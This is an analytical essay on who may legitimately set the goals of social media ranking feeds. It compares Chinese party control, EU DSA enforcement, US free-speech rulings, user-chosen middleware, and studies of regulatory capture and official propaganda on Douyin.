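
On 28 November 2025 the party's Politburo held a study session on what it calls the online "ecosystem". In the official account, which appears in English in CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi Jinping said governing it concerns both national security and the people's vital interests. He listed party leadership first among five principles and "putting the people first" second.

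The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, developed the argument a year later in Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang, 2026), he calls a good online environment an important public good that benefits everyone. China has 1.125 billion internet users, and what they see affects their mood, their trust in one another and their willingness to work together. Zhuang writes that some platforms still put traffic ahead of responsibility. Because the abuses have both online and offline causes, involve several ministries and cross borders, he argues that one body, the party, must make everyone act together. He reports that between 2021 and 2025 the authorities removed 828 million pieces of illegal or undesirable information and acted against 170 million accounts.

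The CAC's magazine makes the appeal more simply in *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), quoting Xi's remark that nobody wants to live in a space full of lies, fraud, abuse and violence.

Much of this argument is right. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce another's and nobody can easily exclude those who don't pay. An internet without swindlers comes close to that, and a single company that cleans up its feed bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit. The argument shows that some authority has to act for everyone, but not that this authority must be a party no one can vote out. It is also a much stronger argument for removing fraud than for promoting mainstream values. The figure of 828 million includes both illegal items and merely undesirable ones, so a reader can't tell how many were swindles and how many were complaints about officials.

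Zhuang's second reason for control is harder to treat as a public good. He quotes Xi as saying at the same session that a party that fails the test of the internet will fail the test of staying in power long term, and that this is no exaggeration. Zhuang bases his case for the urgency of the whole programme on this remark, which the account published in 2025 did not include.

A supporter would say that if party rule gives the country stability and growth, keeping the party in power also serves the people. But the public can test whether party rule does this only by hearing evidence against it, and feeds are one of the main places where people would hear that evidence. When the body that decides what feeds promote also cites public approval as its mandate, it has helped produce that approval.

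The party's answer is the "mass line", its doctrine that officials must learn from the people and act on what they learn. Zhuang wants officials to use the internet to find out what the public thinks, and to treat every online controversy as a chance to hear complaints and solve the underlying problem. In practice, complaints about information cocoons have led to new tools, though weak ones. According to the CAC's magazine, a list of forbidden practices issued in January 2026 led delivery and other service platforms to make 63 changes, including to time estimates and commissions.

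Responsiveness of this kind improves decisions and gives people some protection. But the party still chooses which complaints count, and those who complain can't replace it if it ignores them. The magazine also lists among the year's achievements that the party's voice has become the strongest in cyberspace, which fits poorly with the idea of the party as a listener. By Raz's test, the party has a fair claim to authority over fraud and perhaps over children's screen time. Its claim is weakest over political content, because it has a direct interest in what people see about it.

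### What a parliament can hand over

The EU can cite elections as a basis for its authority. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, approved the DSA in July 2022 by 539 votes to 54. The Council, made up of ministers from member states whose voters choose them through national elections, agreed in October. On Lazar's "who" test, this gives the EU a much stronger initial claim than the party or TikTok has.

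But those votes decided little. Parliament voted for a duty to reduce "negative effects" on civic discourse, well-being and other broad matters, and left the European Commission to work out what that means for each platform, including whether a fourth dieting video is too many. The Commission, whose members citizens don't elect, investigates a company, drafts the findings against it and decides on the fine. When an engineer at TikTok raises a ranking penalty to satisfy an official, the change is only indirectly and weakly connected to anyone's vote.

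Defenders reply that every modern legislature delegates. Parliaments don't vote on how much of each pesticide lettuce may contain, and nobody thinks food law illegitimate for that reason. The European Parliament also elects the Commission's president and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. In September 2025, for example, the General Court sided with Meta and TikTok over the annual fee they pay for their own supervision. The judges held that the Commission should have set out its method for calculating the fee in a general act, which Parliament or the Council could have blocked, rather than in individual decisions.

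The comparison with lettuce works for some systemic risks. Whether long runs of dieting videos make teenagers ill is an empirical question, and a specialised agency with access to TikTok's data can answer it better than 720 politicians can. No comparable expertise exists on whether public debate is healthy. If the Commission cited civic discourse to demand a calmer feed, it would be making a political choice that voters never saw. Parliament could fix this by writing the main choices into the law, as the proposed KIDS Act would do for engagement signals and children.

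### The company as editor

Companies also have a claim to set the goal of a feed they built. They say that arranging it is a form of speech, like a newspaper's choice of front-page stories, which few people think a parliament should make.

The US Supreme Court largely accepted the comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing certain posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing, labelling or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without striking down either law. NetChoice, the trade group that sued, had attacked the laws as invalid in every application, and the lower courts had not examined what else they covered, such as private messages.

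The majority nevertheless explained how the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, applies to a main feed. Facebook and YouTube make protected editorial choices when they apply their own standards about which posts to promote, even if they exclude very few. Texas said it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms, but the Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of balance. Article 11 of China's Provisions would therefore be unconstitutional in the United States, and a law requiring feeds to show both sides of an argument probably would be too.

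In a footnote, the Court said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to how users behave and apply none of the company's own standards. Much of the litigation since then concerns such feeds.

| Ruling | Law | What the court decided about feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | California's limits on feeds for minors | A feed that follows editors' directions is likely speech, one that only follows behaviour probably isn't |
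| Federal court in Florida, June 2026 | Florida's 2021 law | A feed that mixes human standards with algorithms is protected |
| Federal court in San Jose, August 2026 | California's limits on feeds for minors | Meta, YouTube and TikTok have not shown that their personalised feeds are speech |

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled that NetChoice could not challenge California's addictive-feeds law on behalf of all its members, because whether a feed conveys a message depends on each platform's algorithm. Meta, YouTube and TikTok then sued for themselves. TikTok argued that its feed does convey a message, roughly that a video fits the company's values and that the user will find it informative or entertaining. Judge Edward Davila was not persuaded. He refused to suspend the law and described the feeds as a mirror of users' own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't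 block California's addictive-feeds law*). The companies appealed, and the case was still before the Ninth Circuit in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*).

Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that deciding what will interest a reader is a judgment, one that editors make all the time. Law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, told the appeals court much the same, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026).

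The scoring formula also counts against the comparison of a feed to a mirror. In the earlier example, the company could reverse the order of videos A and B by changing its weights, while the viewer's predicted behaviour stayed the same. The order therefore depends partly on the company's choices. Davila could answer that these are business decisions and not messages, since the company may give shares a high weight only because they bring in new users. That seems a fair description of many weights, though not of Facebook's attempt to demote posts that were "bad for the world".

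In the Florida case, Judge Robert Hinkle found that the six platforms he examined combine both kinds of ranking, and held that the First Amendment covers the combination. He also wrote in his order, quoted in Masnick (2026), *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*, that no platform could obey Florida's ban on placing posts by or about candidates higher or lower than others, because every post in a feed must be above or below some other post. The case is nevertheless going to trial.

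Oddly, these rulings protect a company most when its feed promotes the company's own view of what people should see, and least when the feed follows users. Lazar, by contrast, argues that a firm that steers millions of people by its own opinions exercises more power over them and so owes them more justification. The two positions are compatible, because Moody limits what the government may do to a company but doesn't give the company a right to govern the public. A newspaper, for example, is protected from government interference but has no right to govern its readers, who can buy another paper if they dislike it.

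Companies say the same of their users, who can delete the app. But a user who leaves Instagram to protest its ranking also loses her friends' posts and her local football club's announcements. That weakens the comparison with newspapers and suggests that people should be able to change who ranks their feed while keeping the app.

### Users who pick their own editor

Users could choose an independent service to rank their feeds. The platform would send candidate posts to the service, which would score them by its own weights and return an order for the app to display. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed such services in 2020 under the name "middleware". The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have built.

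Each user would choose who sets the formula's v and λ for her. A reader could pick a service run by a newspaper, a church or a chess club. A Chinese pensioner could pick one built on mainstream values, and nobody would have grounds to object on his behalf, because he would have chosen it himself.

American law partly supports this claim. Grimmelmann (2019), in *Listeners' Choices*, describes speech as a matching problem in which speakers and listeners choose each other, and finds that courts consistently honour the listeners' choices. *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* cites a 1965 case about a law that made the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law, even though the addressee only had to send a request. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* argues from similar premises for a "freedom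 of attention", which would require ranking software that serves users instead of advertisers.

A platform has little reason to let another firm take over its most valuable product, so users may need a law to get this choice. In May 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, announced a rule that would force platforms to let users choose outside moderators. Masnick (2025), in *Missouri AG Thinks Supreme Court Ruling Lets Him Control Social Media Moderation*, replied that the rule ignores Moody because it would make a company display posts by somebody else's standards. The rule is easier to defend than the Texas law, because it favours no viewpoint and leaves the company's own feed available to anyone who wants it. But it would still force the company to carry an arrangement it dislikes, and the company could make a serious argument against that under Moody.

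In practice, the service can only reorder what the platform has fetched, and it needs data about the user and sometimes about her friends, who never agreed to share it. Most people also keep the default setting, so the default feed would remain the most influential in the country, and somebody would still have to choose its goal.

The objection in principle to letting users choose is that their feeds also affect people outside the app. A user may be happy with a feed full of rage at the other party, but everyone else has to share an electorate with her. Although her choice settles what serves her, it can't settle what she owes them. The experiments that changed hostile posts found small effects, however, so the objection supports narrow limits on angry feeds but hardly justifies letting officials choose her posts.

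### Asking the public

If a feed's effects are public, one could ask the public about its goal without going through a parliament. In a citizens' panel, people chosen by lot review evidence, debate it and make recommendations. Meta tried a version with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in December 2022, when about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual spaces over a weekend.

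A panel can address objections to both surveys and elections. Its members hear opposing arguments before they decide, unlike people who answer a pop-up survey, and they don't have to seek re-election. But Meta chose the question for its panel and could ignore the answer. The Oversight Board has the same defect. A parliament could fix this by promising to vote on a panel's proposals.

Ranking software can also look for agreement on its own. In an invented example, 700 users in one political camp and 300 in the other respond to two posts.

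| Post | Likes among the 700 | Likes among the 300 | Total likes | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on the smaller camp | 630 (90%) | 30 (10%) | 660 | 10% |
| A report on unsafe bridges | 420 (60%) | 180 (60%) | 600 | 60% |

A feed that ranks posts by likes puts the attack first, but one that ranks each post by its approval in the camp that likes it less puts the bridging posts first by a wide margin.

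Community Notes, the system that adds explanations to posts on X, works on this principle without asking anyone's politics. Volunteers rate proposed notes, and a model fits each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates the viewpoints from patterns in the ratings. If a note's support comes only from raters who usually agree with one another, the last term accounts for that support and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If people who usually disagree both like the note, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, so the score rises. In the version the company published, a note generally needs a score of about 0.40 before everyone sees it.

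Agreement is a poor guide in some of the cases that matter most. A majority and a powerful minority can agree to ignore a third group, and early campaigns against slavery or for women's votes would have scored badly in almost any divided society. Somebody also has to decide whether to promote agreement, and how much. Supporters can reply that the score need only be one term among several, with a modest λ, so that divisive posts still appear. That addresses the worry about silencing but leaves open who has the authority to set the goal. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing values for AI does not by itself make its morally controversial outputs politically legitimate. Similarly, finding out which values people share can inform whoever has the right to set a feed's goal, but it does not give anyone that right.

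So the claims are partly compatible. A user has the best claim to decide what serves her. A legislature has the best claim to limit what harms others, preferably with advice from a panel and always subject to appeal in court. The company may decide the rest as long as users can realistically switch to another service. None of these claims gives anyone an obvious right to make a feed favour content for the good of the nation, though some democracies do this.

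### Democracies that order promotion

Canada's Online Streaming Act became law in April 2023. It lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, make orders about how services such as Netflix and Spotify present programmes, including how easily Canadians can discover Canadian ones. The CRTC cannot require a specific algorithm or source code. The Act does not cover most videos that users upload to social media, though the regulator can extend it to some of them.

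The limit on algorithms restrains the regulator less than it appears to. Suppose the CRTC required three Canadian titles among the ten on a service's home screen. For one viewer, the third-best Canadian title scores 0.60 and the eighth-best foreign title scores 0.85. The Canadian title gets its place if λ, the amount added to its score for being Canadian, is above 0.25. The regulator would therefore be setting a minimum for λ without mentioning it. The company would choose only the method, and could instead reserve a row for Canadian titles or have an editor pick them. Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chairman, told senators in 2022 that he did not want to manipulate the algorithms himself but wanted the companies to do so to produce a particular outcome.

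YouTube warned that promoting Canadian videos could backfire. If Canadians are shown videos they don't want and skip them, the system rates the videos lower and recommends them less abroad, where Canadian creators find much of their audience. This follows from training feeds on viewers' behavior, though a company could avoid it by leaving promoted views out of the training data.

The EU has a similar rule for video on demand. Its Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires member states to ensure that European works make up at least 30 percent of each catalogue and that services give them prominence. It suggests a special section on the home page, a search filter or banners, and allows exceptions for small services.

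As written, these laws closely resemble Article 11. All three specify a kind of content to favour, call for it to be prominent and leave the ranking weights to the company. Under Canada's Broadcasting Act, the system should strengthen the country's political and social fabric, an aim that a Chinese official could also endorse. If the only objection to promoting mainstream values were that a state should never favour any content, it would apply to Canada and the EU as well.

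The most important difference is that the Canadian and European categories are open to every opinion, while the Chinese one excludes opinions that contradict mainstream values. A programme is Canadian mainly because of who made it, and a film is European because of where its makers live and work. A documentary that accuses the Canadian prime minister of corruption can therefore qualify as Canadian. China's category depends on what a programme says, so a film about corruption in the party's leadership can't qualify by having a Chinese director. Even the United States has accepted a rule of the Canadian kind. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, reasoning that it protected free local broadcasting and not a particular message.

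Opponents in Canada can also contest the goal and win. The Conservatives voted against the Act and promised to repeal it, which the next parliament can do with an ordinary majority. The CRTC holds public hearings before it makes orders. The CAC also publishes drafts for comment, and comments may have helped soften some clauses of the Provisions, but no party in China can campaign on a promise to delete Article 11.

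Canadian courts add a further check. When the CRTC ordered large streaming services to pay 5 percent of their Canadian revenue into funds for local production, Amazon, Apple and Spotify challenged the order in the Federal Court of Appeal, which suspended the payments in late 2024 until it could hear the case. If the CRTC issued an order on ranking, the companies could also argue that it violates the constitutional guarantee of free expression. A Chinese platform may sue over a particular fine, at least in theory, but the judge can't strike down the Provisions as unconstitutional, and the courts work under the leadership of the party whose values the Provisions promote.

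Finally, people must be free to argue in the feed itself that its goal is wrong. Canadian YouTubers campaigned against the Act on YouTube. In China, party newspapers print sharp criticism of how platforms carry out their duties, as Guangming Daily did with the cocoon tools. But if an essay argued that the party has no right to guide public opinion, platforms would have to treat it as harmful and take it down or bury it, which makes it harder for critics of the rule to persuade others to change it.

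The Canadian and European rules may still be unwise. They also protect domestic producers, who lobbied for them, and a viewer in Toronto may reasonably prefer Korean drama. She has to put up with a row of Canadian shows, as she does with other laws she voted against. Her position would be different if the CRTC began to favour programmes that praise national unity. Even if Parliament unanimously passed a law requiring this, Quebec separatists would be right to say that it had no authority to rig the debate against them.

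## How companies, governments and media can capture the goal

Political scientists and economists speak of capture when someone turns a rule or a regulator away from the public interest and toward a narrower one. A parliament with every right to limit what feeds do can lose control of the result in this way. Accusations of capture are common but much easier to make than to prove. Canadian producers, for example, lobbied for the streaming rules and gain from them, but this doesn't prove that they distorted the rules to suit themselves.

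### A test for capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in a 1971 article, though he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. A licence requirement, for example, can keep out new competitors. An essay in ProMarket lists the words "as a rule" as the article's first weakness because they overstate the case. Stigler accepted that some regulations plainly hurt the industry they cover.

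He also recommended inferring a law's purpose from who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will almost certainly find one. Suppose a law made every video app pay a million euros for a yearly audit. Meta could easily afford it but a start-up couldn't, so Meta would gain even if it had fought the law.

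Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. An account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward a special one.
3. Deliberate action by the special interest that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive alone doesn't prove guilt. If a son quarrels with his father a few days before the father is murdered, the quarrel is a reason to question the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

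Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if lobbying makes a rule less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it. They call it strong if lobbying makes the rule do more harm than good, so that scrapping or replacing it would be better. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get regulators to loosen a rule or stop enforcing it. Stigler worried mostly about companies that wanted more regulation, but owners of large feeds usually want less.

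The first step is difficult anywhere. Engstrom (2013) points out that a claim of capture presupposes some idea of the public interest. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that the US Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld when challenged.

That shortcut doesn't work in China, where the party that gains from promoting mainstream values also defines the public interest and leads the courts. Officials who fill a hot-search list with praise of the party are still acting in the public interest as the party defines it. A critic who defines the public interest as what users would choose on reflection will call the same list capture, but a defender of the policy will reject that definition.

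One can still hold officials to their own narrower promises. The Provisions, for instance, forbid manipulating topic lists. A mayor who got a platform to hide complaints about his office would fall short of the party's own standard. This version of the test can expose companies and local officials, but not the national leadership, which sets the standard.

### Delivery apps that wait for each other

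In January 2026 China tried to make its rules harder to weaken by listing what companies may not do. The CAC's trial "negative list" covers apps for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and tickets. According to a Yicai editorial from September, it targets opaque algorithms, discrimination and collusion. Most of the algorithms it covers assign orders or set prices instead of ranking posts, but their owners have the same reasons to resist a rule as feed owners do.

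The CAC called in the platforms on 3 February to demand that they start applying the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). Representatives of 19 companies attended, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). By May the companies had announced their 63 changes. Several promised not to assign orders based on a rider's age, sex or past order choices, and not to charge customers different prices for the same thing based on their browsing or spending history.

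According to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), the CAC complained in the same statement that some platforms corrected only selected problems and that some wouldn't act until their competitors had. The Yicai editorial calls this "surface compliance" and says bad practices return after each round of penalties.

A company may have an honest reason to wait for a rule before it changes. Suppose two delivery apps each earn 100 a day. If only one gives its riders ten more minutes per order, its meals arrive later and some customers switch, so it earns 80 and its rival 115. If both allow the extra time, each earns 97. Either app could accept a rule that binds both, since the rule would cost it only 3, but changing alone would cost it 20. Wang Yubiao, a commentator at National Business Daily, describes this problem in the delivery business,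 where regulators had long left reform to voluntary trials and whoever changed first lost out.

A common agreement removes the trap. In March four authorities, led by the national trade union federation, issued guidelines for negotiations between platforms and workers. By 10 November all 18 chosen companies had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, according to 新华社's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026). Wang adds that China has more than 84 million such workers. Meituan and Taobao's instant-shopping service stopped fining riders for lateness, though Wang notes that frequent lateness can still lead to compulsory training or a pause in orders.

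By Carpenter and Moss's test, selective compliance is not yet capture. The list states a public interest, and companies have deliberately fallen short of it, but the CAC has kept the list and publicly criticized them. Selective compliance would become corrosive capture if companies persuaded officials to accept a count of announced measures as proof that riders were better off. Officials have also shown that they can impose serious penalties under other laws, as when the market regulator fined the travel company Ctrip 5.179 billion yuan in July for abusing its dominant position. That fine was nearly 52,000 times the highest one in the Provisions.

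### Companies that grade themselves and hire the examiner

In the EU, companies can weaken the rule before anyone enforces it, because the DSA requires them to write the first assessment of the harm their feeds may do. Isola quotes TikTok's statement in its 2025 report that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". This tolerance concerns how many similar videos the feed may show someone. TikTok sets the limit, keeps it private and can change it. If TikTok allowed five dieting videos in a row one year and eight the next, it could describe both policies in the same words. Isola also objects that TikTok judges its user controls by how many people use them, which doesn't measure whether those people then see less repetition.

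European civil society groups made similar complaints in March 2025, when they reviewed the first published risk reports from the whole industry. They found that companies wrote too much about users' harmful posts and too little about their own designs, and supplied too little data for outsiders to check whether the safeguards worked.

These reports fit the idea of corrosive capture only partly. In its preliminary findings, the Commission rejected TikTok's assessment of repetition, so the regulator did not adopt the company's version. But the Commission has the staff for only a few such cases at a time, and where it hasn't investigated, the company's own assessment is the only official account of the risk.

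The annual audit is supposed to fill this gap, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The DSA limits this conflict of interest. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the preceding year, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result.

The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, before the law passed, that these audits could be captured. Very few companies are large enough to need one, so an auditor who offends one of them has few other customers. In 2024 Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann expected traditional audit firms to dominate the work and feared that standard checklists, subcontracting and tight deadlines would displace the more ambitious tests that researchers have developed for algorithms.

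Defenders can reply that listed companies also pay their auditors, and that investors find those audits useful. But EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before 1.9 billion euros turned out to be missing in 2020. A financial auditor can at least ask a bank whether the money exists. No such record settles whether a feed has a negative effect on civic discourse, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has more room to give it the benefit of the doubt.

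Both critiques describe incentives, but neither shows that a particular auditor softened an opinion under pressure. Carpenter and Moss would call such influence plausible but unproved. The remedy is cheap enough to justify without proof. The Commission could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all the platforms, so that no auditor depended on the goodwill of the company it examined.

### Official videos on Douyin's trending page

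Rulers can also use a rule about feeds to promote themselves. Lu and Pan (2022) measured how much space the Chinese state takes up on Douyin's trending page in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*. They recorded the fifty topics on the page every hour from 18 March to 17 June 2020. They later collected the 50,813 videos attached to those topics and sorted the accounts that had posted them by Douyin's own verification labels. They left Covid-19 out of the main analysis because it dominated official posts that spring.

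Accounts belonging to the party, the government or official media made 42.5 percent of the videos. Ordinary users made 30.8 percent, celebrities 14.7 percent and other media 12 percent.

Most of the official videos were not about politics. Lu and Pan defined propaganda very broadly to include anything about the Chinese state, even a notice of road closures in Beijing, and anything that disparaged its opponents. Propaganda made up 33.7 percent of the official videos and about 14 percent of everything on the page. Human-interest stories made up another 30 percent of the official videos, and the rest included accidents, pop songs and business news. "Positive energy" stories unrelated to the state, such as one about a delivery man who rescued six people, accounted for 8.1 percent. Official videos were brighter on average than anyone else's and about as short as those of ordinary users. Earlier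 research links both brightness and short length to attention.

The study covers a period before the Provisions, so they can't have caused this presence. The study also can't fully separate popularity from official placement. Douyin had run topics with government departments before, including one in 2018 with the Ministry of Public Security that called on people to salute the police and army. To better estimate what officials wanted on the page, Lu and Pan looked at topics that only official accounts had posted about. Propaganda was more common there, at 49.8 percent of videos from government and party accounts, but still not a majority. This measure is rough because a topic can also attract only official accounts when nobody else finds it interesting.

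In *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025) then examined what official accounts post, whether or not it trends. They collected 5.14 million videos that 18,684 of these accounts posted between June 2020 and June 2021. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts belonged to neither state media nor propaganda departments. Police and other security bodies had the most accounts, with 6,099.

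The researchers used software that compares videos frame by frame and found that only about 10 percent of local videos matched one from a central account. In 55 percent of those matches, the local account had posted first. One such clip shows a nine-year-old girl carrying a lost three-year-old to the police.

People who watched a sample of 18,571 videos classed nearly 49 percent as propaganda. The figure is higher than in the earlier study partly because Lu and colleagues counted stories about a good and moral society, like the one about the girl, as attempts to make people think well of the government. The earlier study had put similar stories in a separate category.

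### Exposure, attention and approval

Lu and colleagues also explain why a government would make such clips when it could order a platform to promote its speeches. A platform can show everyone the same official video, but many people will swipe past it or spend less time on the app.

An official can get a video shown by raising λ in the scoring formula or by making a video that needs a smaller λ. Suppose a speech has a predicted engagement of 0.60 and competes with a comedy clip at 1.00. The platform has to set λ above 0.40 to show the speech, and viewers may still skip it. If the propaganda office instead posts the video of the girl and the toddler, with a predicted engagement of 0.95, a λ just above 0.05 is enough. The platform then gives up only 0.05 in predicted engagement, so it has little reason to resist.

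Some evidence suggests that this works. Videos that central accounts reposted from local ones got more likes, comments and shares than videos the central accounts made themselves. This comparison covers only local videos that a central account chose to repost, though a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, presents it as local government videos outperforming central ones. Central editors can see which local videos are already popular and would tend to pick those, so the typical local video may do much worse.

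More attention doesn't necessarily bring more approval. Lu and Pan's *Capturing Clicks* combines fieldwork among Chinese propaganda workers with an analysis of the titles of 197,303 WeChat posts by 213 city governments. Superiors measure and rank these workers by views and likes, so the workers use clickbait headlines, which leave out just enough information to make people curious. They also post lifestyle tips, but rely more on clickbait because it attracts readers without taking space away from political content. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of the research, posts with clickbait headlines got more views but not more positive assessments.

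An American experiment suggests that a state's videos can gain views while viewers' opinion of that state falls. In *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), people could choose freely among TikTok-style videos for four minutes. On average they watched 27 percent of each Chinese state media video and 28 percent of each video by a pro-China influencer, compared with 20 percent of each entertainment video. Each extra minute of state media was associated with a 0.05-point drop in their opinion of China on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of influencer videos was associated with a 0.1-point rise. Americans probably react to Chinese state media differently from Chinese viewers, so the result can't show what Douyin's users come to believe.

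The clickbait findings also fit Carpenter and Moss's test. The party's stated aim is to guide public opinion, but its local officials have used the work to raise their own performance scores, which is a narrower interest even by the party's definition. Evidence that the leadership uses promotion to stay in power doesn't meet the test in the same way, because the party counts staying in power as part of the public interest. A critic has to reject that premise openly, because the numbers alone can't disprove it.

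### New owners for TikTok's American feed

American officials worried that the Chinese government could capture TikTok's feed, and their remedy created a similar worry about the American government. A law of April 2024 required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app, and barred any cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. President Trump extended the deadline several times, and the business passed to a new joint venture on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, a fund based in Abu Dhabi, each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. The venture took charge of moderating content and retraining the algorithm on American users' data, while Oracle hosts and secures the algorithm.

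Within days, users complained that videos critical of the government's immigration raids were getting no views or failing to upload, and that they couldn't send the word "Epstein" in private messages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation into whether TikTok was suppressing criticism of Trump. The company said a power failure at an American data centre had caused upload problems and made view counts wrongly appear as zero.

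People had reasons to suspect bias. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, whose administration had negotiated the deal. Trump had said in September 2025 that he would make the feed "100 percent MAGA" if he could, then added that it would treat every group fairly. But a motive and a week of problems are weak evidence of bias. A technical fault would also affect political videos, and people who expect censorship are more likely to notice when a political post fails than when a recipe does.

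A comparison of the feed before and after the change would be better evidence. There is a baseline from 2024, when Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi ran 323 tests with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. They trained each account on videos favouring one party and recorded what TikTok recommended. Republican accounts got about 11.8 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and differences in likes, views and followers did not explain the gap.

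ByteDance ran the algorithm at the time, so a Republican lean under the new owners wouldn't prove that they introduced it. If researchers repeated the test and found a much wider gap, that would be evidence of a shift. They would still need internal documents or testimony to show that somebody intended it, because retraining a model on different users can change its recommendations without anyone intending a political result. The complaints of January 2026 justify such a test but fall well short of proving capture.

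### A guaranteed place for news

News organisations ask for better treatment in feeds by arguing that they serve the public interest, a case few other businesses can make as well. On Weibo, media accounts already label their own posts for extra weight. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom recommended in July 2025 that YouTube give prominence to public service broadcasters such as the BBC, and said the government should legislate if necessary. Australia's news bargaining law of 2021 requires any platform the government designates to give publishers 14 days' notice of ranking changes likely to affect their traffic significantly.

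European publishers wanted the DSA to stop platforms from removing or restricting their content. The European Parliament refused in 2022, but the European Media Freedom Act later gave them a weaker privilege, which has applied since August 2025. Before a very large platform suspends or demotes a media outlet's content for breaking the platform's own terms, it must generally give reasons and allow the outlet 24 hours to reply. Outlets claim this privilege by declaring, among other things, that they are editorially independent and subject to regulation or a recognised code. In the formula, a platform has to wait a day before giving a newspaper's post a negative v, but it can give a blogger's post one immediately.

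Some of these demands serve readers. An election report may be worth protecting from a hasty moderator. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that adding posts from credible outlets slightly reduced hostility between parties, though users enjoyed the feed less. Lobbying for such a rule is capture only if the rule moves policy away from the public interest.

A permanent bonus comes closer to Stigler's original account, in which established firms use a rule to keep out new ones. Suppose an old newspaper and a two-person website publish reports on the same council meeting. The website's report scores 0.60 and the newspaper's 0.50, but the newspaper gets an extra 0.15 for being on an official list, so its report ranks first. The newspaper then gets more readers, earns more from advertising and can hire another lobbyist. The website may close before it qualifies for the list.

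A bonus can also weaken the press as a check on power. If a government decides which outlets are on the list, an editor has a reason to hesitate before running a story that would embarrass the minister in charge. This isn't inevitable, since newspapers have long received public subsidies without losing their independence. The risk depends a good deal on whether officials can remove an outlet for what it publishes.

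### American pressure on European enforcement

A foreign government can also try to change the rules about feeds. The United States has campaigned openly against the DSA, which it describes as a threat to American companies and to Americans' freedom of speech. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign rules and fines aimed at American technology companies. In August the State Department told its diplomats in Europe to lobby to have the DSA repealed or amended, according to a cable that Reuters reported.

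The pressure increased after the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against X, on 5 December 2025. The fine was for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data, and did not concern how X ranks posts. Within two weeks the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the DSA, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

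The American argument has some force where the DSA affects lawful speech. The Commission's case about TikTok's repetitive videos concerns lawful posts, and a company might apply a European change to its ranking everywhere because running one system is cheaper than running two. European officials would then have influenced the feed Americans see. But the EU can fairly reply that it regulates services offered in Europe, and that companies can run a different feed elsewhere, as TikTok now does in the United States.

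Carpenter and Moss wrote mainly about capture by regulated industries, though they accept that other interests can capture a rule. In this case, companies and a government are working toward the same end. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he would work with Donald Trump to push back against governments that pursue American companies and demand more censorship. This makes the evidence of intent and action unusually good.

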